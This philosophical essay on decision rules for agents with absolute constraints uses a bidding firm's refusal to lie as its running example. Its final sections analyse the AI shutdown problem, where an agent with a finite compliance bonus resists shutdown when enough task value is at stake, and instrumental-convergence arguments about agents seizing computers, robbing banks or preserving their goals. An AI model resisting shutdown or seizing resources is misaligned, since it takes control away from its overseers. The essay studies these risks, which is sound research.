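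The conflict can also cost money. Suppose a manager will bid for a contract on the firm's behalf on Friday. An honest manager would earn the firm 60, while an unscrupulous one would lie and earn it 100. The firm counts a lie told in its name as a loss of 50, but only on the day of the lie.

| | Honest manager | Unscrupulous manager |
|---|---|---|
| Value on Monday | 60 | 100 |
| Value on Friday | 60 | 50 |

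On Monday, the firm would pay up to 40 to replace an honest manager with an unscrupulous one. On Friday, it would pay up to 10 to get the honest manager back. If each change costs 5, a firm that doesn't look ahead will fall into a money pump, making both changes and ending up 10 poorer, with the manager it started with. A firm that subtracts 50 for a lie at any time avoids this because it prefers the honest manager on both days.

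A firm that looks ahead will not pay on Monday for a change that it expects to reverse. But it will pay for an irreversible appointment that commits it to lying later. This is a strange preference for a firm that refuses to lie, and a defender of the firm will probably say that hiring someone because he will lie is already deceitful. If so, the constraint forbids the appointment on Monday too. That answer seems right for the manager, but it doesn't remove the conflict over the five tenders, where the firm refuses to lie on Monday and later wishes it had lied.

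People's rankings sometimes change as time passes. Hammerton notes that many people would rather have had a very painful experience yesterday than be about to have a moderately painful one. If both were still to come, they would choose the moderate one. But he thinks this applies only to how people judge their own lives. When they are told that someone they love either had a very painful operation yesterday or will have a moderately painful one today, they hope it is the moderate one.

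A single ranking of entire histories can avoid the conflict if it gives earlier lies lexical priority over later ones. The firm first compares histories by how many lies it tells on Monday, then breaks ties by Tuesday's lies, and so on. Money matters only if the histories tie on every day. On any given day the past is fixed, so the firm refuses to lie whenever it can, even to prevent five later lies. It also never changes its mind, because the ranking stays the same and it already prefers the honest manager on Monday.

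The ranking also gives odd results in other cases. Suppose that on Monday the firm can choose, without lying, between telling one lie on Thursday and telling five on Friday. Under the ranking, it chooses the five, because Thursday comes before Friday. It would also give up any amount of money now to avoid a single lie next year. A refusal to lie does not seem to commit anyone to either choice.

### Maximising within permitted acts

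In Sen's alternative description, an agent that follows a rule keeps an ordinary ranking of outcomes but chooses only among acts that it permits itself. If *S* is the menu and *K*(*S*) is the set of permitted options on it, the agent picks an option from *K*(*S*) that no other option in *K*(*S*) beats. The constraint is self-imposed, since the firm could submit a deceitful bid but does not consider it. Bossert and Suzumura's model of the guest who leaves the last apple has the same structure.

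If the constraint forbids the same acts whatever else is on the menu, a theorist can turn it into a ranking by placing every permitted act above every forbidden one and otherwise keeping the agent's original order. The constraint and the ranking then always predict the same choice, the best permitted option, provided that the menu includes at least one permitted option and the agent knows which options are lies.

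Refusing to lie and minimising lies differ when every option is a lie. Suppose a client asks whether the firm has done similar work before, and "yes", "no" and silence would all mislead him. If the firm ranks its options, it picks the least bad lie. If it follows a self-imposed constraint against lying, the set of permitted options, *K*(*S*), is empty, and the firm needs a further rule to choose. A moral theory on which all three responses are wrong violates Brown's condition that there are no moral dilemmas.

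Brown argues that allowing some outcomes to be incomparable would not help, because an option should then count as one of the best if nothing beats it, and a finite menu always includes such an option. He finds moral dilemmas implausible. But an agent still has to do something, so a constraint that gives no guidance in this case is at least incomplete.

The two descriptions also differ when the bids a firm permits itself depend on the menu. Suppose a firm rules out only the most deceitful bid available. Scruples aside, an honest bid is worth 60 to it, an exaggeration 75 and an outright lie 90. It chooses the exaggeration from all three. Without the outright lie, the exaggeration becomes the most deceitful bid, so the firm bids honestly. This violates dominance, because the honest bid is wrong in the first choice and right in the second, although the exaggeration is available in both. No fixed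 ranking of the three bids fits these choices, but Sen's approach easily does. A theorist who prefers a ranking can redescribe the exaggeration as "the most deceitful bid available", just as one can redescribe the guest's apple as the last one.

Sen's approach still leaves the firm's choices in conflict over time. If the firm's underlying ranking depends only on money, and hiring an unscrupulous manager is a permitted act, the firm will hire him on Monday. On Friday, if letting him bid counts as lying, the firm must replace him, however much that costs, whereas with the time-indexed utility function it would pay at most 10. To avoid the conflict, the firm would have to dislike its future lies as well as refuse to tell present ones.

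### Whether a matching ranking captures the reason

A ranking may predict every choice the firm makes and still misdescribe why the firm refuses to lie. Portmore argues that an agent-relative form of consequentialism accounts for constraints more plausibly than a framework of side constraints does. Schroeder, in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, grants that every plausible moral theory has a consequentialist equivalent that gives the same verdicts, but denies that this gives anyone who rejects consequentialism a reason to adopt it.

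One argument for consequentialising is that it combines common-sense verdicts with the attractive idea that an agent may always bring about the best outcome. Mark Schroeder objects that the attractive idea is about what is good, which isn't the same as what is "good relative to the agent". Andrew Schroeder objects that, to match an absolute constraint against lying, a consequentialiser must say that a lie the agent tells now is infinitely worse, relative to her, than an otherwise similar lie that someone else tells or that she tells tomorrow. Someone can firmly refuse to lie without believing anything like this about the value of lies.

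Dreier later goes further, claiming that two moral views with the same verdicts about every act are the same view in different notation. Drawing on the philosopher Philippa Foot, he suggests that people have no idea of a good outcome that is independent of what they ought to choose. If so, calling the honest outcome better just means that the firm should choose it.

But saying that the firm refuses because the honest outcome is better does not explain the refusal if "better" means only "what the firm should choose". As Portmore accepts, followers of Immanuel Kant and utilitarians could agree about which acts are right and still disagree about what makes them right. Frances Kamm, for example, argues that constraints exist because people are inviolable, which means that nobody may use them in certain ways. The firm can affect how many people someone wrongs without affecting whether people have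 this status. A ranking that counts wrongs therefore leaves out the status, which on her account explains the constraint.

*The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* denies that even the verdicts always match. It argues that attempts to consequentialise Kantian ethics and Aristotle's virtue ethics either omit features that affect which acts are right or include them and no longer yield a substantive form of consequentialism. Hedges and colleagues similarly object that economists who add features of the decision process to the outcomes represent people as if they maximised a utility function, even when the description of how those people decide includes no such maximisation.

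Reasons can also show in attitudes that don't involve a choice. Suppose the firm cannot remember whether the bid that won it a contract last year overstated its experience. A firm that prefers honest wins to deceitful ones hopes that the bid was honest. A firm need not hope anything about last year if it merely excludes deceitful bids from its present options, or if its utility function counts only its present lie. Jeffrey's theory would represent this hope as a preference for the news that the bid was honest. Asking about such hopes could help distinguish a constraint from a lasting preference for honesty, but it probably wouldn't show whether the firm cares about the client or about its own record.

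## Absolute refusals when outcomes are uncertain

A firm with a side constraint against lying can reject every lie if it knows which of its options are lies. Often it knows only how likely each option is to be a lie, so it needs a rule for how much risk of lying to accept. The most obvious candidate is to assign a very large negative value to deceit.

### Every finite cost has a price

As in the original bidding example, a large enough contract outweighs a fixed cost of deceit. If the cost is 50, the deceitful bid is worth 40 against 60 for the honest one when the prize is 100, but 850 against 600 when the prize is 1,000. In general, the firm lies whenever the prize *V* and the cost *c* satisfy

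$$V > \frac{c}{0.3}$$

An agent that assigns an act a penalty of 50 will still do it for a payoff above about 167. With a penalty of a million, the payoff needed is about 3.3 million. Increasing the penalty raises the payoff needed, but a large enough payoff will always outweigh it.

This assumes that the value of money has no upper limit. *Morality Under Risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2018) considers a value function that is bounded. Saving a life is worth 10, and the value of curing mild headaches rises with the number cured but never reaches 10. No number of cured headaches then outweighs a life, although every value is finite. The firm could value money the same way. If a contract worth *V* has utility 150*V*/(*V* + 50), a contract worth 100 has utility 100, one worth 1,000 has utility 143, and none reaches 150. Lying then gains at most 0.3 × 150 = 45, so giving it a disutility of 50 is enough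 to prevent it, however large the contract.

It is hard to decide what counts as one prize. Suppose the client splits the contract for 1,000 into ten contracts of 100 and awards all ten on the basis of a single bid. The firm refuses to lie if it values them together, at utility 143, but lies if it values them one by one, at utility 1,000. Lee-Stronach describes the same problem for someone who gives $1,000 to a charity that cures headaches. If each donation is valued from zero, paying in instalments counts as doing more good than paying at once, even though it cures the same headaches. If past donations count, the value of today's gift depends on everything the donor has ever given.

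### Continuity and P6

A firm can refuse every option that is certain to involve a lie, whatever the gain, and still satisfy continuity, as the firm with capped utility does. Its preferences conflict with continuity when it also refuses every *risk* of a lie.

Let A be an honest 1,000, B an honest 100, and C a lie that earns nothing. Continuity requires some probability *p* at which the firm is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble that yields A with probability *p* and C otherwise. If utility equals money and a lie costs 50, this happens when

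$$1{,}000p - 50(1-p) = 100$$

which gives *p* = 1/7. The firm would therefore risk a lie with a probability of up to 6/7 for a chance at the larger sum. If a lie costs a million, it still accepts a risk of about 9 in 10,000.

If a firm will not risk a lie for any amount of money, no value of *p* makes it indifferent between the gamble and the 100. If *p* is below 1, the gamble carries some risk of a lie, so the firm prefers the 100. If *p* equals 1, the gamble is certain to yield an honest 1,000, which the firm prefers to the 100.

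Savage's P6 leads to the same conflict without assuming known probabilities. Suppose an agent prefers act *f* to act *g*, and pick any outcome, however bad. P6 requires that we can divide the states into finitely many events such that the agent would still prefer *f* if it yielded the bad outcome in any one of them. Let *f* pay an honest 101 in every state and *g* an honest 100, and let the bad outcome be a lie. However finely we divide the states, at least one event is not null, because together the events cover every state. If *f* yields a lie in that event, the firm prefers *g*, which violates P6.

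*Generalized Subjective Lexicographic Expected Utility Representation* (2016) uses a condition of this kind to derive the Archimedean property, also called continuity. Utilities without it are called non-Archimedean, because some differences between them are infinitely larger than others.

### Two levels of utility

Treating deceit as infinitely bad doesn't solve the problem, because any chance of an infinite loss, whether one in two or one in a million, gives an infinite expected loss. The firm would be indifferent between an option that is probably a lie and one that almost certainly isn't. Lee-Stronach calls this the Permissiveness Problem.

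A better approach is to keep the numbers finite and put them on separate levels. In 1954, the mathematician Melvin Hausner worked out what remains of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory without continuity. As *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) states his theorem, an agent's preferences over lotteries are complete and transitive and satisfy independence exactly when a list of utilities represents them lexicographically. The agent compares expected utilities at the first level and considers each later level only if all earlier levels are tied. If one level is enough, the preferences also satisfy continuity.

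With two levels, *u*₁ and *u*₂, the agent prefers act *A* to act *B* if and only if

$$E[u_1(A)] > E[u_1(B)], \quad \text{or} \quad E[u_1(A)] = E[u_1(B)] \ \text{and} \ E[u_2(A)] > E[u_2(B)]$$

For the firm, *u*₁ can be −1 for a lie and 0 otherwise, and *u*₂ can be money:

| | Prize of 100 | Prize of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest bid | (0, 60) | (0, 600) |
| Deceitful bid | (−1, 90) | (−1, 900) |

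The firm bids honestly whatever the prize, because 0 is greater than −1 and it never considers the money. It also satisfies independence, because it calculates an ordinary expected utility at each level.

*Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (2025) notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern had briefly entertained lexicographic utility themselves. It also discusses later versions in Savage's setting, including a 1991 theory by the economists Lawrence Blume, Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel. Their agent has a single utility function *u* but a ranked list of probability functions *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on. It compares acts by

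$$\sum_s p_1(s) \cdot u(f(s))$$

and uses *p*₂ only if they tie. An event with zero probability under *p*₁ but not under *p*₂ is possible, but it matters only as a tie-breaker.

Here the priority is in the agent's beliefs rather than its values. This could suit a firm that wants to treat some far-fetched way of lying by accident as a tie-breaker. It doesn't produce an absolute refusal, because the agent weighs any lie that has positive probability under *p*₁ against money in the usual way.

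### When tiny risks decide everything

A firm can rarely reduce the probability of a lie to zero. Its bids may repeat claims that employees made up. Suppose the firm counts this as deceit, and its normal checks leave a two-in-a-million chance that a bid contains such a claim. Extra checks would halve that chance but cost 10 million. With two levels of utility, the firm compares (−0.000002, 0) with (−0.000001, −10,000,000) and pays for the extra checks.

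If a firm puts minimizing its risk of lying first and uses profit only to break ties, profit will almost never affect its choices, because real options almost never carry exactly the same risk. The firm would give up any amount of profit for any reduction in that risk, however small, and if it could avoid the risk entirely by never bidding, it would never bid.

### A limit on the risk

In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Jackson and Smith (2006) asked how a moral theory with an absolute prohibition should handle uncertainty. In their main example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. Nobody knows whether he is doing it on purpose. If he isn't, shooting him means killing an innocent person, which the theory forbids.

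Forbidding every act that might break the rule would rule out practically everything, while forbidding only acts that are certain to break it would rule out practically nothing. The natural compromise is to permit an act if the probability that it breaks the rule is below some limit.

Jackson and Smith object that this compromise can lead to contradictory instructions. Suppose the limit is 5 percent. The firm can submit two profitable bids to different clients, and each repeats a claim that has a 3 percent chance of being invented, independently of the other. Each bid is within the limit, so the firm should submit it. But the chance that at least one of them is deceitful is

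$$1 - 0.97^2 = 0.0591$$

or 5.91 percent, which is over the limit. So the firm should submit the first bid and should submit the second, but should not submit both.

The firm could avoid the contradiction by applying the limit only to individual bids. But after 23 such bids, it would more likely than not have deceived someone, and after 100 the chance would reach 95 percent. If the firm instead applied the limit only to whole plans, it would have to decide how many bids belong to one plan.

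### Whose risk counts

*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, 2008) defended the limit for prohibitions that rest on what each individual is entitled to object to. In the bidding example, each client faces a 3 percent chance that the firm deceives her. The chance that the firm deceives at least one of them is 5.91 percent, but no individual faces that chance, so no one can complain about it. The firm may therefore submit both bids.

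This is a good answer if the firm objects to deceit because of what it does to the client. It is less convincing if the firm mainly cares about its own record, because two risky bids are worse for that record than one.

Lee-Stronach argues that the reply also fails when a single person faces several risks. A doctor treats one patient for three conditions. Each drug's chance of harming her is acceptably small, but the combined chance over the whole course of treatment is not. Similarly, if both of the firm's bids went to the same client, she would face the full 5.91 percent risk. Aboodi and colleagues could count the bids as one act or as two, but they would need a reason that doesn't depend on the answer they want.

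In another reply from 2008, Patrick Hawley proposed that the agent first eliminate every option above the limit, including combinations of acts, and then choose among the rest by another rule, such as expected utility. The firm can submit neither bid, either one, or both. It eliminates "both" and submits the more profitable bid.

That works for the firm, but sometimes every option is over the limit. In Lee-Stronach's example, a doctor has to treat thirty patients. Drug A has a 0.9 chance of suiting each patient and drug B has a 0.1 chance, and the wrong drug does harm. The chance that drug A suits all thirty is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent, so giving it to everyone will almost certainly harm somebody. Every other combination is riskier. Hawley's first step therefore eliminates every option, although drug A is clearly the best choice for each patient.

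Lee-Stronach attributes the problem to prohibitions that apply regardless of the alternatives. Suppose the firm has to send one of two drafts. One has a 10 percent chance of containing a lie, and the other certainly contains one and has no compensating advantage. A rule against sending any draft with more than a 5 percent chance of containing a lie forbids both. But the first draft is better in some states and worse in none, so the firm should send it. Lee-Stronach proves that if a prohibition applies regardless of the alternatives and covers some acts that only might break the rule, it must sometimes either forbid an act that dominates every other option or leave unsettled whether an act is permissible.

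A rule that compares the available options can avoid this result. The lexicographic rule does so by choosing the draft with fewer expected lies, but tiny risks can still determine which draft it chooses.

### Ignoring unlikely states

Lee-Stronach's own solution is to keep the lexicographic rule but have the agent first drop any state that is much less likely than some other state and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. The cutoff can vary with the stakes, the quality of the evidence and the time available. The agent should use the cutoff that, when followed as a policy, does best by the lexicographic standard under those conditions.

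In the example, an official must decide whether to raise the speed limit for self-driving cars. She gives pedestrians' safety lexical priority over passengers' enjoyment. For safety, raising the limit has a 0.001 chance of a result worth −1,000, and keeping it has a 0.45 chance of a result worth −2. The expected value for safety is therefore −1 if she raises the limit and −0.9 if she keeps it. Under the plain lexicographic rule she keeps it, however much the passengers would enjoy going faster. With a cutoff of 1 to 99, she ignores the 0.001 chance and raises the limit.

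The same method gives the firm consistent instructions for its two bids:

| State | Probability | Compared with both claims being true |
|---|---|---|
| Both claims are true | 0.9409 | 1 |
| Only the first is invented | 0.0291 | about 1/32 |
| Only the second is invented | 0.0291 | about 1/32 |
| Both are invented | 0.0009 | about 1/1,045 |

With a cutoff of 1 to 19 (a 5 percent limit), the firm ignores every state in which it deceives a client. It may submit either bid or both.

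But adding more bids doesn't change the ratio of 1 to 32. The firm could submit a hundred bids and treat itself as certain to be honest, despite a 95 percent chance of deceiving someone. It could avoid this by distinguishing only between "no lie" and "at least one lie". With two bids, a lie would then be about 1/16 as likely as no lie, so the firm could not ignore it. Lee-Stronach says that which description to use depends on whether the moral theory concerns risks to particular people or the risk that someone or other suffers. That seems right, but it means the cutoff limits the total risk only if the firm also describes the states suitably.

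### Rounding expected violations

Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, proposes a different rule, intended for artificial agents with absolute constraints. It rounds the expected seriousness of a violation instead of ignoring small probabilities:

1. Give each violation of a duty a negative weight, such as −1 for a lie.
2. Multiply each weight by its probability and add up the results to get the act's expected weight.
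3. Round the expected weight to the nearest multiple of some number *n*, which depends on the context.
4. Choose the act with the highest rounded weight. If there is a tie, choose the one with the higher expected value, without rounding.

Suppose *n* is 0.1. A bid with a 3 percent chance of being deceitful has an expected weight of −0.03, which rounds to 0, so the firm can submit it for the money. A bid that is certain to be deceitful has a weight of −1, which no prize can outweigh.

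This rule accounts for how serious a violation would be. A one-in-a-thousand chance of deceiving one client has an expected weight of −0.001, which rounds to 0. The same chance of deceiving a thousand clients has an expected weight of −1. An agent that ignored all one-in-a-thousand chances would treat the two cases the same.

The rule also works better when every option is risky. Suppose the firm must choose between two drafts, one with a 20 percent chance of containing a lie and the other with a 20.0001 percent chance, and the riskier draft would earn a million more. Both expected weights round to −0.2, so the firm chooses the riskier draft. A tiny difference still matters near a rounding boundary, since −0.0499 rounds to 0 and −0.0501 rounds to −0.1. Barrington defends this sensitivity by arguing that if extra value could always justify a little more risk, the agent would just be maximising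 expected value.

Rounding does not remove Jackson and Smith's problem, which still arises with the two 3 percent bids. Their combined expected weight is −0.06, because the calculation counts a lie to each client separately, and this rounds to −0.1. If the firm considers the bids together, it may therefore submit either but not both. If it considers them one at a time, each rounds to 0 and it may submit both.

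Barrington discusses an extreme version, in which an agent splits an act that is certain to kill into *n* acts that each have a 1/*n* chance of killing. The suggested remedy is to round more finely once the agent has taken some risk. Suppose the firm rounds to the nearest 0.05 after its first bid. The second bid's weight of −0.03 is closer to −0.05 than to 0, so the firm refuses to submit it.

The remedy stops risks from piling up, but the firm has to remember the risks it has taken, and the order of the bids determines which client it turns away. If the rounding keeps getting finer, a firm with a long history ends up nearly following the plain lexicographic rule, under which tiny risks decide everything. If the rounding becomes coarse again after a while, the firm can spread out its risky bids. Barrington presents the rule as a simplified proof of concept and doesn't specify how quickly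 the rounding should change.

### What rounding does to independence

The lexicographic rule violates continuity but satisfies independence, while rounding violates both. Suppose the firm can either earn an honest 100 or tell a lie for 1,000, and it chooses the honest 100. Now suppose it must choose between a 3 percent chance of the honest 100 and a 3 percent chance of telling the lie for 1,000, with nothing otherwise. Both expected weights round to 0, so the firm compares expected sums of 3 and 30 and chooses the chance of lying. This reversal violates independence. A firm with a 5 percent limit would make the same choices.

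The reversal makes the firm's choices inconsistent over time. If the firm could wait to see whether the 3 percent chance came up, it would choose the honest 100. Beforehand, it would pay up to 27 to commit to a lie that it would later refuse to tell.

Barrington illustrates the violation with Ronnie, who is pointing a revolver at Amber. One of the revolver's 100 chambers is loaded, and Ronnie has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives.

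| | The loaded chamber is next (0.01) | Another chamber is next (0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| Ronnie fires | Amber dies | Amber gets a fright |
| Ronnie doesn't fire | many other people die | nothing happens |

If Ronnie knew that the loaded chamber was next, he should not fire, because preventing any number of deaths would not justify killing Amber. If he knew that another chamber was next, he should not fire, because he would frighten her for nothing. But he doesn't know which chamber is next, the 1 percent risk rounds to 0, and many lives may be at stake, so he should fire. Together, these three verdicts violate a form of the sure-thing principle (P2).

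Barrington thinks the result makes sense for Ronnie. If Ronnie had full information, he would have either a duty not to fire or no reason to fire. He has a reason to fire and no duty against it only because he is uncertain.

An agent may also prefer to stay uncertain. Suppose a firm's bid has an expected value of 90 and a 3 percent chance of being deceitful, and the firm can check the doubtful claim for free. If the claim turns out to be invented, the firm will have to withdraw, so checking reduces the bid's expected value to 0.97 × 90 = 87.3. The rounded weight is 0 whether or not the firm checks, so the firm would pay up to 2.7 to avoid finding out.

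That preference is embarrassing for a firm that objects to deceit. Barrington's rule can partly avoid it, because violations normally reduce an act's ordinary value as well as its weight. If a lie also lowers the value by 200, the unchecked bid is worth 90 − 6 = 84, and the firm checks. But this works only if a lie lowers the ordinary value by more than the bid's expected value of 90. A valuable enough bid would therefore still lead the firm to choose ignorance, even though no bid would lead it to tell a certain lie.

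The rules compare as follows, assuming that the firm may always decline to bid:

| Rule | Axioms | A one-in-a-million risk of a lie | A hundred bids with a 3 percent risk each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite cost of 50 | keeps continuity and independence | costs 0.00005 | submits each bid worth more than 1.5 |
| Lexical priority | keeps independence, loses continuity | outranks any amount of money | submits none |
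| Limit of 5 percent per bid | loses independence, and continuity at the limit | has no effect | submits all, with a 95 percent chance of at least one lie |
| Rounding to the nearest 0.1 | loses independence, and continuity at the boundaries | rounds to 0 | submits all, unless earlier risks make the rounding finer |

A finite penalty handles small risks and long series of bids most sensibly, but it is the only rule in the table that lets an agent tell what is certainly a lie if the prize is large enough. Rounding seems the best of the other rules for an agent that must sometimes take risks, provided the agent keeps track of them.

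### Lexical priority for a shutdown instruction

Lexical priority is more attractive when an agent can be sure of complying. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) applies lexical priority to the shutdown problem, which is to design an artificial agent that shuts down when told to, neither prevents nor causes the instruction, and otherwise does its work well.

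In their model, an act has two parts, *a* and *x*. The first records whether the agent shuts down, and the second is what it does about its task. The agent must never block a shutdown that its user wants or cause one that she doesn't want. Its preferences about shutting down must also be independent of its preferences about tasks. If there are finitely many ways to do the task and the agent can rank all the acts, its utility is then a sum:

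$$u(a, x) = u_1(a) + u_2(x)$$

A fixed *u*₁ cannot satisfy both requirements, because the agent will sometimes shut down when the user wants it to keep running if *u*₁ favours shutting down, and will sometimes resist a shutdown if *u*₁ favours running. Benavoli and colleagues prove that *u*₁ must depend on the user's instruction. They give the agent a bonus for following it, and this bonus must exceed any difference in value between ways of doing the task.

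A finite bonus is enough for one task, but the agent may have several. Suppose each task is worth 10 and the bonus for complying with shutdown is 25. The agent complies if resisting would let it complete two tasks, worth 20, but resists if it could complete three, worth 30. Enough tasks will outweigh any finite bonus, just as a large enough contract outweighs any finite penalty for lying. An infinite bonus would secure compliance, but the agent would then no longer prefer a good way of doing its task to a bad one, because infinity plus 5 is no more than infinity plus 3.

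Two levels of utility solve both problems. The first level is 1 if the agent follows the instruction and 0 if it doesn't, and the second is the total value of its tasks. No number of tasks can outweigh the instruction, and the agent can still rank its tasks while it obeys.

The word "requires" in the title is too strong for this argument. A large finite bonus works if the number of tasks has a known maximum, or if their total value has a ceiling, like the one on the value of curing headaches. The result shows that a *fixed* finite bonus fails when the value at stake can grow without limit. It assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. The version with two levels also assumes that a mistaken user may misjudge tasks but never the shutdown instruction.

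The model avoids the problem of tiny risks by treating each act as either following the instruction or not, so no act has merely a small chance of interfering with a shutdown. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that the problem would return for a rule such as "do not kill". A robot that gave this rule lexical priority might refuse to drive out for coffee, because driving always carries some risk of killing someone. They think an instruction to shut down is easier to handle because its requirements are fairly clear and because engineers can prepare for the consequences, as airlines do by having a pilot ready to take over from the autopilot.

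That defence is reasonable when the instruction arrives, but weaker for everything the agent does beforehand. If one way of updating its software had a one-in-a-million greater chance of disabling the shutdown button than another, an agent that gave lexical priority to avoiding such interference would choose the safer update, however much useful work it had to give up.

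## Artificial agents that refuse deception or resource seizure

An artificial agent can have a reason to resist shutdown even if nobody gave it the goal of surviving, because it can usually do more towards any goal while it is running. Similar reasoning suggests that an agent with almost any goal would gain from acquiring resources and avoiding interference. Refusing to deceive or to seize resources would then often make an agent's goal harder to achieve.

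### Why most goals call for resources

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that AI systems with harmless goals may still behave harmfully. An example in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) is a robot whose only goal is to play chess well. It needs computing power, and money would buy it chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, such as survival, keeping their goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

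Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, and Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, both object that Bostrom conflates the claim that resources would help an agent achieve its goal with the claim that the agent will pursue them. Gallow points out that a billion dollars would help most people with their goals, but few people try to become billionaires, because trying would take too much time and probably fail.

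A preference about means affects only the second claim. If the chess robot's utility function counts only chess results, the robot steals computing power whenever this raises its chance of winning. It won't steal if the function also subtracts a large enough penalty for theft, just as the firm wouldn't submit a deceitful bid. Omohundro allowed for this by describing the drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

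The rest of the argument doesn't require the agent to ignore the means. A robot that refuses to steal still has a use for computing power and will rent it if it can. Objecting to certain means can even give an agent a new reason to avoid interference. If the robot objects to any lie it will ever tell, it has a reason to stop its programmers from retraining it to lie next year. It has no such reason if it objects only to lying now.

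### Drawing an agent's desires at random

Gallow tests the convergence thesis by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, about whose desires we know nothing. A function *D* gives each possible world *W* a number that measures how well it satisfies her desires. We draw these numbers at random, and the draw meets three conditions:

- No world has a higher expected number than any other.
- A number is as likely to be a given distance above that expected value as below it.
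- Knowing how much she likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much she likes the others.

Sia then chooses the act with the highest expected utility. Gallow argues that for real decisions each world should include which act she performs. Sia then never has to rank "won honestly" as the result of a lie, so Savage's impossible acts are not a problem here. She may like or dislike any means, so a random Sia is as likely to prefer leaving a bank alone as to prefer robbing it. Gallow proves that the same is true of any two acts in any one-off decision. With *n* acts, she has at least a 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of choosing any given one.

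Gallow does find three biases. The first is towards acts that leave less to chance. If the numbers come from the same normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of an act's expected utility is

$$\sigma \sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

where $P_A(W)$ is the probability of world *W* if Sia does *A*. For an act with a certain result, the square root is 1. For a coin toss between two worlds it is about 0.71, because a good world and a bad one partly cancel out. Acts with certain results are therefore more often extremely good or extremely bad by Sia's standards, and the extremely good ones get chosen. If she can choose one act with a certain result or either of two coin tosses, with no world in common, she picks the certain result about 37 percent of the time and each toss about 32 percent.

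The second bias is towards keeping her desires. Suppose Sia can either keep them and then choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make her choose *a*. She compares the world where she changes and gets *a* with the better of the two worlds where she doesn't change. If the values she assigns to the three worlds come from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times out of three. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal doesn't thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it still has. This challenges the general thesis more than it challenges Gallow's calculation, in which Sia judges the change by the desires she has beforehand.

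The third bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia sees five prizes, one a day, and may take only one. She takes the first only if she prefers it to the other four, so she waits four times out of five. But this is not a bias towards survival. If Sia can either stay safe and end the game or play Russian roulette, with another such choice each time she survives, the same reasoning makes her more likely to play.

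Gallow concludes that these biases give some reason for worry but don't show that catastrophe is the default result of building a superintelligence. None of them is a bias towards resources as such.

### Gaining resources for later use

In an exchange on *All of J. Dmitri Gallow's Comments + Replies*, Jeremy Gillen objected that none of Gallow's models include actions like the ones on Bostrom's list. An agent gains resources to improve its position later, but a one-step model doesn't include any later steps. Gallow replied that the aim was to prove things about every model, not about a particular one.

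The paper covers sequences of choices, but its theorem about pairs of acts does not address Gillen's point. Suppose that on Monday an agent can seize a rival's computers or leave them alone. On Tuesday it can carry out any of ten projects if it has the computers, but only two if it doesn't. That makes twelve plans, each leading to a different world. If the agent's desires are random and identically distributed, it is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans. But ten of the twelve plans begin with the seizure, so the best plan begins that way five times out of six.

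This is Gallow's third bias, and here it favours seizing resources. However, the figure of five in six depends on the assumption that Sia's liking for one world tells us nothing about her liking for another. An objection to seizing computers would make an agent like all ten of those worlds less. If we add a random attitude to the seizure itself, equally likely to be a like or a dislike, the chance of seizing falls towards one half as that attitude gets stronger. Gallow's model lets an agent care about means but makes a consistent objection to them very unlikely, because it would take ten independent dislikes.

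### Power as a range of options

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives the convergence thesis a more sympathetic test. A random agent has a randomly drawn utility function over final outcomes and faces a decision tree. Tarsney assumes that swapping utilities between outcomes never makes a utility function more or less likely, that no region of possible utility functions has zero probability, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. An agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries over outcomes. Tarsney defines "wider" in four ways:

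| One position gives more power than another if | How likely a random agent is to choose it over the other |
|---|---|
| it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more | more than half, but less than certain |
| it extends the range of lotteries in every direction | certain |
| it would offer all the same lotteries and more if some outcomes swapped places | at least half |
| it would extend the range in every direction if some outcomes swapped places | more than half, but less than certain |

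Money and computing power help with almost any project, so they might widen an agent's options in every direction. If they do, the agent will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to get them. But Tarsney admits that few real choices meet either of the first two definitions, because almost every choice rules out some option.

No definition of power that ranks all positions can predict what a random agent will do, because which position is more useful depends on what the agent wants. Suppose there are three outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving an even chance of each of the other two. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving the others at 1/5 each. An agent that likes all but one of the outcomes will choose the first position, where it is certain to get an outcome it likes, over the second, where its chance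 is 4/5. An agent that likes only one outcome will choose the second, where its chance is 3/5 instead of 1/2.

The thesis predicts more when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Most expected utility maximisers would be tempted to seek such power unless they already expected to do very well or would lose a lot by trying. The thesis would predict less about agents in a world like the present one, where no one can get that much power and trying is risky.

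Tarsney's agents choose without regard to their own past choices, so any preference about means has to be part of how the outcomes are described. If the outcomes are just projects, an agent that seizes the computers can still do everything it could have done without them. But if they include "project finished without seizing anything", seizing the computers makes that outcome impossible. Seizure then no longer counts as more powerful under the first two definitions, though it may still under the last two.

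Tarsney agrees that if an agent could be averse to seeking power, we can't be certain what it will do, since the aversion could be arbitrarily strong. But if we know nothing about the agent, an attraction to power is as likely as an aversion, so random agents might still choose power more often than not. The example with the computers supports this. The argument is a good reason not to expect a refusal to seize resources to appear by chance, but we can't infer from it what happens when someone deliberately trains an agent to refuse.

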